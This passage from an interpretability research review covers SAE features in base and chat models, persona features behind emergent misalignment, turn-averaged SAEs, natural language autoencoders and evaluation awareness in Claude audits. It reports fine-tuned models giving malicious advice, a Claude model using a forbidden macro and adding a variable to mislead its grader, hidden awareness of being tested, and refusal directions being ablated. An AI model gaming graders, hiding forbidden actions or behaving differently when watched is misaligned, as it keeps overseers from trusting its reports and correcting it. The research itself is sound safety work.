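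They did find signs of such changes with the original penalty. In 109 cases, a chat-only and a base-only feature had almost the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9), and 60% of these pairs were active mostly in different contexts. With BatchTopK, no chat-only feature had such a close match among the shared or base-only features. This makes it less likely that the 134 features are single features from the base model used in new contexts, though each could still be a combination of several.

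To test more directly whether chat models reuse base-model features, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chats increased the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3%. The features of a base model can therefore describe most of a chat model's activity.

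However, different features become active in the two models. Galichin and colleagues found that the models' vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13–17% of web text tokens. Of the features active in either model on these tokens, only 10–50% were active in both.

Their only case study of behaviour concerns refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They measured a refusal direction as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests at the last template token before the reply. For each model, they then picked the 64 features from the base SAE that responded most to harmful requests, and only 5 features were on both lists.

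Combining the 64 features chosen from the chat model produced a direction that controlled refusals. Removing this direction reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the original refusal direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. The 64 features chosen from the base model worked much worse. Removing them left about 70% of replies safe, and adding them caused refusals in fewer than 5% of cases.

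This is good evidence that chat training can build a behaviour towards users largely from features the base model already has. It doesn't rule out new features, because a dictionary trained on a base model can only describe the chat model in terms of the base model's features, and the combined direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction. The base model also has no chat template, so its prompts ended differently, and some of the difference between the two lists may come from formatting.

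One could instead follow each feature through training. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune a dictionary made before fine-tuning along with the model to see how far each feature moves. Comparing a base model with its chat version this way could help separate features that have changed direction from those that have only become active in new contexts.

### Villains in GPT-4o

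Further training of a chat model can also show which features its behaviour depends on. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests from one subject, such as health or car maintenance, with incorrect answers. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. After training on bad car advice, for example, it told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

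To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on text from GPT-4o's pre-training, and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000.
3. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
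4. They read the passages that activated these ten most strongly.

The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", is active on quotes from morally questionable characters and, in chats, on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Three others concern sarcasm: long passages of deliberately bad advice, sarcastic remarks in reported speech, and sarcastic fictional characters. In chats, these three are most active when a user tells the Assistant to be sarcastic. The rest of the ten include features for conflict in fan fiction, scathing reviews and first-person narration.

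Strengthening any of the ten features made the original GPT-4o more misaligned, and steering against them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. The toxic persona feature also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. It became more active even when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, although the models didn't yet give misaligned answers in the tests.

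These features look like a loose group of related character traits rather than a single "bad assistant" feature. The toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts more often but not to make more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase errors. The ten feature directions are closer together than random ones but clearly distinct, and no fine-tuned model behaved exactly as if only one feature had been strengthened.

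Wang and colleagues suggest that a base model learns many personas from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that make such advice more likely, along with their other habits. OpenAI's reasoning models provide some independent support. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT when working out a reply, but versions rewarded for wrong answers sometimes described themselves as a "bad boy" or used the names of well-known jailbreak characters.

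An SAE trained on pre-training text may favour features for characters in that text. Arditi's partial replication in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B is useful here because he trained his dictionaries on the chat models, using about 70% pre-training text and 30% chats, plus a small amount of harmful data. He compared the models before and after fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

Some features again related to characters. One in Qwen is active on fictional villains such as Sauron, and one in Llama is active on jailbreaks that ask for an evil persona. Another Llama feature, for gaslighting and coercive relationships, made the model describe how it would isolate and manipulate people if it ruled the world. Removing ten selected features from one layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers in each model, though not to zero.

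Two of Arditi's findings complicate the account. The villain and manipulation features also became more active, though less so, after fine-tuning on good medical advice. Perhaps chat training suppresses these features and almost any further training weakens the suppression. In a preliminary comparison, Arditi also found more features relevant to misalignment with dictionaries trained on chats than with one trained on pre-training text alone, so some of these features may be easier to recognise in conversations with an AI.

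In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced persona features to their likely sources. In four open-weight models, harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and the Assistant's identity. They searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that caused misalignment and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned.

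A feature chosen because it changed during fine-tuning might be a by-product of the fine-tuning. To address this, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a set of persona directions before creating any misaligned model and compares their effects with those of random directions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a rival explanation, that harmful fine-tuning damages the network's ability to keep characters apart in addition to making bad ones more prominent. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires as different characters. If the Assistant still turned malicious, a change of persona would be enough to explain it.

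### Reuse and rewiring

The villain features are strong evidence for reuse because strengthening a feature for fictional villains also makes the Assistant malicious. If the Assistant's character had separate machinery, this should only make the model write about villains. The result agrees with the finding that generic speakers in Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce the same emotion probes as users and assistants, and with Claude 3 Sonnet's assistant feature, which is also active on interviews.

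These experiments show that general character features can change the Assistant, but they are weaker evidence that its ordinary behaviour depends on those features. A helpful reply might normally rely on features that chat training created. Vetter and colleagues' assistant-identity features would be good candidates for testing this. One could look for them in the base model and check whether they are active there for a librarian or a customer service agent.

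A more fundamental objection is that chat training could create a subsystem without adding any directions. Suppose the base model has one feature for an upset speaker and another for a gentle tone, and that in novels the first raises the second only if the next speaker is kind. Chat training could strengthen the connection so that an upset user always leads to a gentle reply from the Assistant. Both directions would stay the same, and a crosscoder could classify both features as shared, but the network would have a new mechanism for responding to users.

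There are signs that this happens. The small overlap between the two lists of refusal features shows that chat training changes which features respond to a request. Anthropic's graphs of refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggest this. A subsystem depends on how its features are connected, so counting new directions can't rule out a subsystem.

Researchers could test for rewiring by using a shared dictionary to build attribution graphs for a base model and its chat version on the same dialogues, including some between two people, and comparing the connections. If chat training strengthened the link from distress to gentleness as much when a nurse answers a patient as when an AI answers a human, it would have improved a general mechanism for conversation. If it strengthened the link only when an AI answers a human, the network would have a dedicated mechanism made of general-purpose parts.

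## Reading whole conversations and auditing models before release

A mechanism for responding to users would have to work across a whole conversation, but an ordinary dictionary breaks down activity one token at a time. If 128 features are active on each token, a 300-token reply produces 38,400 feature activations. In the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic lists this volume as one of two practical problems with using SAEs to study transcripts. The other is that many features describe syntax or particular words, which rarely matter for safety. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (the technical report published with the model), Anthropic's researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant features but still found the work unwieldy.

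SAE training also makes this harder because it doesn't push the SAE to separate lasting properties, such as what the user wants, from the details of individual words.

### Averaging over a turn

Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tackle this in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* by changing only the SAE's input. For a turn of *n* tokens, they average the residual-stream vectors,

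x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

and train the SAE to rebuild x̄. A turn is one Human or Assistant message, so each message gets a single list of active features, however long it is.

Averaging over the tokens of a turn favours whatever persists through it. In a made-up example, a polite tone adds 2 units along its direction at every token of a 100-token reply, while a comma feature adds 10 units at each of five commas. Politeness contributes 2 units to the average, and the commas contribute only 0.5.

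Der and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the real chatbot conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Their main dictionary, at a layer about 70% of the way through the network, has 32,768 features, with an average of 128 active per turn. They trained it on about 1.58 million averaged turns and compared it with an ordinary SAE of the same size, trained on the 266 million tokens in those turns.

In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and the Assistant answers 95. The correct answer is 88. The averaged features for this reply include one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and another for stating false numerical facts with confidence. The token-level features cover digits and number systems, but not the mistake.

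The label may be too specific. Claude wrote it after reading the 25 turns that activated the feature most strongly. If the chatbots in the dataset usually get such puzzles wrong, Claude would have given the same label to a feature that responds to the puzzles themselves. Running the reply again with 88 in place of 95 would show whether the feature responds to wrong answers or only to the puzzles.

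For a broader comparison, the researchers used 2,000 turns held out of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged how well each list of feature labels identified the turn among ten texts and how fully the list described the turn. The researchers ranked token-level features both by highest activation in the turn and by total activation, so there are two sets of token-level results.

| Test | Averaged | Token-level, by peak | Token-level, by total |
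|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the turn among ten texts | 73.9% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Wins comparisons of how fully the labels describe the turn | 87.9% | 67.0% | 60.2% |
| Average rank for description among five lists (1 is best) | 2.03 | 2.47 | 2.36 |

Token-level features are better at identifying a text because they often match its exact words, while averaged features are better at describing it. The size of that advantage in description depends on the judge. When the researchers wrote the start of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control the format, the averaged features won only 49.1% of comparisons, no better than chance. The similarity between labels and a summary of the turn, which can be measured without a judge, is also slightly higher for averaged features (0.663 against 0.617 for the peak-ranked features).

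### Users in the averaged features

Der and colleagues trained their main dictionary only on Assistant turns, so its features mostly describe replies. The paper describes no feature for a user's age, gender or occupation. The researchers also trained dictionaries on both user and Assistant turns to build attribution graphs for whole conversations, and one feature in these dictionaries concerns what a user is trying to do.

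The researchers ran Qwen on a 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a chatbot refused a request, then complied, and eventually began repeating itself. In their graph, which they simplified by hand, features for AI safety disclaimers, nuclear weapons and domination in earlier turns lead to a feature for jailbreak prompts, which leads to one for repetitive text. A graph made from token-level features had no jailbreak feature and linked the repetition to features for chemical names and a data format. This is only one conversation, but it shows that the method can handle conversations far longer than the prompts of about a hundred tokens in Anthropic's 2025 study.

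To find features for flattery, the researchers told Qwen either to flatter users or to be honest with them, then looked for features much more active in the flattering replies. The top ten include one for compliments, one for agreeing with a user's statements and one for congratulating people on events in their lives. Separate features for praise and agreement are consistent with the steering experiments on Qwen and Llama, although nobody steered with these particular features. The list is also noisy, with a feature for friendly goodbyes in first place and one for jailbroken personas in seventh.

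Training only on chats can make general-purpose features look specific to dialogue, the reverse of the bias in Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries. Der and colleagues ran a 26,920-token investment report through the dictionary as though it were one turn. One of the most active features was labelled "Informational financial and investment advice responses". The report wasn't a response to anyone, so the feature seems to represent investment writing, and the label includes "responses" only because of the text Claude based it on. The same could be true of a feature labelled as flattery of users.

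Averaging also discards information. When the averaged dictionary reconstructs individual tokens, its squared error is 1.8 times the vectors' average squared length, which is worse than guessing zero everywhere. It can't show whether a user was upset at the start of a message and calm by the end. A feature that adds 10 units at a single turn-boundary token would contribute only 0.1 to the average of a 100-token turn, and many of the chat-only features in Gemma 2 2B are active mainly on such formatting. If a small core tracks who is speaking and is active at turn boundaries, averaging would nearly erase it.

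A nested version avoids some of this loss. Half of its features learn to reconstruct the average, while the whole set learns to reconstruct each token. It reconstructs tokens almost as well as the ordinary SAE and recovers a feature for wrong answers in the number puzzle, but its labels describe turns less fully.

### Describing an activation in words

Anthropic's more recent audits also use a tool that produces text instead of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser *V*, receives one activation vector *h* and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the error

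L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The verbaliser gets a higher reward when its description leads to a closer reconstruction of the activation. Like SAEs, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) therefore have to compress an activation and then reconstruct it, but they compress it into a passage of text rather than a few active features.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. To start both models off with ordinary prose, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both models on these descriptions before the main training. The finished NLAs for three Claude models accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

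Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions reveal user traits that the context implies, such as gender or occupation. On five tests where they knew what information to expect, descriptions for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 became more informative during training, though some gains were modest. They point out that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests measure progress in training and don't show that NLAs have any special access.

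A correct description of a user's occupation also doesn't show that the network represented it. An activation might carry only "ward" and "night shift", and the verbaliser, as a full language model, could add "nurse". The researchers acknowledge this possibility. An SAE's encoder is much simpler, so it is less able to add information that the activation doesn't contain.

The two tools also suit different questions. A dictionary feature stays the same across texts, so researchers can check whether it is active in a novel, compare its direction with others, and clamp it. An NLA writes a new description each time and doesn't show the geometry of the representations or which part of the vector prompted a phrase. But it can describe things for which no feature exists, and researchers don't have to choose a concept beforehand, as Sofroniew and colleagues did for their emotion vectors. It may also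 read nonlinearly encoded information that SAEs and probes miss.

Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### A user taken for a Russian speaker

The clearest finding about a user's identity comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions pointed to a hypothesis that the user was a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. References to Russian appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

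Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted the names of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, each with a different language switch. The language of the reply appeared persistently, long before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. They therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

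The training data is good independent evidence for the cause of the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the network represented something about the user. Such examples could teach a network only to predict a Russian reply after certain kinds of English, and counting the word "Russian" doesn't distinguish a predicted reply from a representation of the user.

Editing the descriptions could help here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues elsewhere changed a few words in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and making matching changes to related words altered how Opus 4.6 ended a rhyme about half the time. Changing the user's supposed first language in a description, without changing anything it says about the reply, would test whether the model acts on a belief about the user.

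In another case from the audit, a user asked Claude to compute a sum by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out beforehand. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude read the question, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's result. References to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave the answer, so the researchers think it registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

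### Checking for invented detail

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. To find out which claims were reliable, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out every checkable claim in the descriptions.

Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

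The researchers also considered whether the two models had developed a private code that carried information readers couldn't see. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French barely affected the reconstruction. The descriptions also agreed well with the active SAE features, although they were often more specific than any feature.

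All the checks for false claims test claims about the text, which have a right answer, so they can't measure how often a description is wrong about how the network represents the user. The description of the Russian speaker is more credible than most because it was repeated over many tokens, but it is still an interpretation.

### When the other party may be a tester

In many audits, the "user" is a researcher or another language model playing a part. A model that recognises this may behave better than it otherwise would, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs can detect evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 when the model doesn't mention it. They used NLAs to describe 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test.

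Two of 50 real coding sessions met this standard, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced a suspicion. In a blackmail scenario like the one Sofroniew and colleagues used, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but one description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

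Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers tried to change it and checked whether the measurement changed too. They steered Claude with the difference in activations between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a matched control. On all six evaluations they sampled, detections rose when they added this direction and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, detections fell or stayed level in all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

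This is fairly convincing evidence that the measurement tracks something about being tested. The percentages mean little, because the 50-token rule is arbitrary. If one description in a thousand referred to a test by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would count as showing awareness. The rule can also miss cases. In the blackmail evaluation, Claude voiced its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it.

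Recognising a test is also different from representing the conversation partner as a tester. On a set of programming problems, some descriptions named the benchmark. A network could do this by recognising the style of the problems, without representing anything about whoever sent them. The direction used for steering has the same ambiguity, since it comes from a statement about the situation.

During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to a grader whom the variable would mislead, although the visible output never mentioned a grader.

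In the other case, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Claude almost always chose an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and steered with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did under random steering, which is causal evidence that its answer depended on an internal representation of the reward. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and apparently can't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

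Later system cards report how common such states are. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and adds that the model doesn't always express either. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the card, hidden awareness of being graded occurred in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk. This awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work rather than the code. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

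The figures rose again with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card's results, in which 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying network, also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models.

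The 43% figure probably understates how often the network represented a test, because a transcript in which it did so without any visible effect on its choices would score between 2 and 5. The figure also doesn't show how the model would have acted without that representation. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect.

Suppressing the representation and running the same test again would provide one. The system card for Mythos Preview has a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness, so Anthropic has at least used this approach. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering was more effective than more complex methods in earlier work of the same kind on Claude Sonnet.

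The role test would check whether the same directions are active when Claude reads about people who know or suspect that they are being judged, such as a student sitting an exam or a shop assistant who thinks a customer may be a secret inspector. If so, Claude's awareness of testers would be another general-purpose representation that it applies to itself.

### A change of priorities at Anthropic

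This comparison may not be a priority for Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that the team's main aim had long been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how those components interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards basic science on how models think and generalise.

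One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so investigators want to know what a model represented when it acted. Nanda explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change in 2025, when it gave up on complete reverse-engineering and turned to work it could test on current models.

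The new priorities favour evidence about a single state at a single moment, such as whether Claude believed it was being tested and whether that belief changed its behaviour. This evidence can be causal, and it comes from the newest production models. But an investigator can show that a belief about a tester caused an action without knowing whether the network uses the same representation for a character in a novel, or how that representation relates to the millions of other features in a dictionary. Outsiders mostly see selected excerpts and percentages, which they can't reanalyse to answer these questions. Evidence on how user and assistant features relate to each other will therefore probably come mainly from open-weight models, where anyone can examine the whole dictionary.

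## Measuring how features group across a whole dictionary

With a whole dictionary, researchers can measure how closely each pair of features is related and check whether the features about users and assistants form one group. They have compared feature directions and counted which features are active together, but rarely on chats with an AI. The closest they have found to a dialogue group so far is a very large cluster in Gemma 2 2B that is disproportionately active on text from chat rooms and parliamentary debates.

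### Neighbours by direction

Templeton and colleagues examined the features around three features in Claude 3 Sonnet, measuring closeness by cosine similarity. The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are for other San Francisco sights, such as Alcatraz. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for distant tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye are further still. Separate clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases and laboratory techniques surround an immunology feature, and legal immunity is far from it.

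The third neighbourhood surrounds a feature for inner conflict. It is the most relevant of the three because a feature of that kind was active when Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. One region concerns trade-offs, a nearby one opposing principles and legal conflicts, and a more distant one emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt, though the divisions between them are not clean. The regions differ in the kind of conflict, not in who experiences it, as one would expect of general-purpose features.

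This is weak evidence, because the dictionaries came from text without chats and none of the three neighbourhoods is centred on a feature for dialogue or flattery. A neighbourhood also shows only what lies near a chosen feature, not where a group ends or whether the rest of the dictionary contains equally tight groups.

### Groups by co-activation

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, clustered a whole dictionary and tested whether features that are used together also lie together. Their dictionary has about 16,000 features for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model, divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which features were active in each block. For each pair of features, they then calculated several measures of association. The one that best matched the directions was the phi coefficient:

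φ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / √(Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ))

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the shares of blocks in which features *i* and *j*, respectively, are active, and Pᵢⱼ is the share in which both are active. The coefficient is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that are always active in the same blocks.

A clustering algorithm then divided the features into a preset number of groups. With two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English group split into one for scientific papers and one for short text and dialogue, including chat comments and parliamentary proceedings.

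To compare these groups with the features' directions, Li and colleagues also clustered the features by cosine similarity alone. The agreement between the two sets of groups was 954 standard deviations higher than after the researchers shuffled the labels. In a second test, a simple classifier predicted a feature's group from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

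So features used in the same documents tend to lie close together. The standard deviations show how certain it is that this link exists, but not how strong it is, because with thousands of features even a modest link would be many standard deviations from zero.

The dialogue group is also a poor candidate for a subsystem. Every measure of association recovered the code and mathematics group, but the dialogue group appeared when the researchers divided the features into three groups. In a dictionary of this size, a group that broad presumably includes many features for informal English that have nothing to do with speakers. Since the speakers in parliaments and most chat rooms are people, any speaker features in the group are probably for conversation in general.

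### What position alone can produce

Co-activation is especially misleading for features at turn boundaries. Suppose turn boundaries make up 2% of tokens, and two features are each active on 1% of tokens, always at a boundary. If they activate independently of each other at boundaries, both are active on 0.5% of all tokens, 50 times the 0.01% expected by chance, even though they share only a position.

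In a million tokens, the pair would occur together 5,000 times instead of the 100 expected by chance. The phi coefficient would be 0.49, and the excess would be about 495 standard deviations. Measured only at boundaries, the same pair has a phi coefficient of 0.

Counting by blocks makes the problem worse. A 256-token block of such a chat has about five boundaries, so each of the two features would be active at least once in about 97% of chat blocks and in no blocks of code or continuous prose. Two features could therefore have a phi coefficient close to 1 even if they were never active on the same token. Blocks of this length suited Li and colleagues, who were studying features that share a document, but they can't show whether features about a user work together.

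### Modules in feature graphs

Later studies build a graph that links strongly associated features, then search it for densely connected modules. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this across the layers of Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. On each prompt, they linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. They removed features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each remaining connected set as a module.

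When a prompt asked for China's capital, removing the China module and strengthening the Nigeria module changed the answer from Beijing to Abuja. Swapping countries this way gave the intended answer in 96% of cases, but swapping verbs did so in only 48%.

Deng and colleagues didn't study users or dialogue, and their method would need changes before it could be used for either, because two features active only at the turn boundary in a single prompt have a correlation close to 1 whatever they represent. But their results show why researchers shouldn't group features by their labels. None of the modules from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

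Some apparent groups of Assistant features aren't evidence of a module, because they result from how researchers sorted the features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) had a language model sort feature descriptions into seven categories, one of which covers the Assistant's persona, greetings, apologies and offers of help. The researchers wrote that category into the model's instructions. Danilov and colleagues likewise sorted the features of their proposed Assistant core by their effect on the output, so it is still unclear whether those features form a cluster.

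*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a cluster that seems closer to conversation. Its three corners correspond roughly to third-person writing, first-person writing, and second-person writing combined with instructions. A group that separates "I" from "you" could help a network keep track of speakers. However, the paper reports medium confidence in this reading and describes all three corners as mixed. The feature most associated with the first-person corner has a label about non-profit organisations and donations.

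The largest recent search uses neurons instead of dictionary features. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts, almost all from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, through Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they found the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next token. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then searched the resulting graph for communities.

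They tested each community by removing it, and also by keeping it and removing the other neurons in the same layers. The second test left in place any neurons that were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Communities of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline.

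Common phrases account for 42.3% of the communities, and the suppression of particular words for another 19.5%. None of the named classes concerns users or dialogue, but this is weak evidence about chat models because the prompts contained few if any conversations with an AI. The researchers also gave the labelling model eight classes to choose from, none of them for dialogue, so it would have had to put a community about dialogue under "topic" or "other". Shilov and colleagues warn that failing to find a community doesn't show that none exists.

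In the same study, removing any single neuron from the "an" community barely changed the predictions, while removing several together disrupted them. If features for the Assistant overlap in the same way, a test that removes them one at a time could make a real dialogue module look unimportant.

### Splitting, absorption and the random seed

Any count of clusters also depends on how the dictionary divides up concepts. In a larger dictionary, one feature for an upset user might split into several, for users upset about work, money, illness and so on. These would lie close together and look like a cluster of dialogue features, although they all came from a single concept. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting by testing whether two features together identify a concept much better than one. In Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, this test detected splitting for words starting with L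 but not for words starting with N.

Absorption has almost the opposite effect. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for an upset user and a specific one for bereavement, with perpendicular directions of length one. A message from a bereaved user activates each at a strength of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If training tilts the bereavement direction halfway toward the general one, the bereavement feature alone can reconstruct the same vector at a strength of about 1.41, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The general feature then stays off whenever the user is bereaved.

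The two features now have a cosine similarity of 0.71 but are never active together on such messages. A map of directions would place them close together, while a co-activation graph could separate them. Absorption was more common in the wider and sparser Gemma Scope dictionaries, so a larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem.

A third difficulty is that retraining a dictionary changes many of its features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both its encoder and decoder weights. By this standard, two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model,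 two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret without being reproducible. A cluster of twenty convincing features for the Assistant might contain only six or seven that a second training run would recover. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

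Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure is higher partly because the test is looser. It compares only decoder directions and lets several features share a match.

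The features that rarely reappeared had little effect on predictions and were mostly active on surface details, such as word fragments, punctuation and formatting. Some turn-boundary features could belong to this unstable group, although frequent use should make them more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs covered much the same region of the activation space, even though the individual directions changed. A search for a dialogue group should therefore compare the space a group covers as well as its list of features.

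### A shared store of concepts

Representations can be tightly connected without being specific to one subject. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports a small set of representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that many different computations use. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which specialised brain processes share information through a common store. The researchers take no position on whether language models have experiences.

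Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. For layer ℓ, they average this effect over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Combining this matrix with the weights that turn the final layer into predictions gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Strengthening the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Unlike the features of a learned dictionary, these directions are fixed in advance by the vocabulary. The researchers define the workspace as combinations of a few such directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

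They tested its role by swapping one concept for another inside the network.

| Task | Swap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | Soccer for rugby | Claude names rugby |
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider for ant | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Give the capital, language or continent of France | France for China | The answers change to those for China |
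| Name a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish for French | The answer changes from García Márquez to Victor Hugo |
| Continue the same Spanish passage | Spanish for French | Claude carries on in Spanish |

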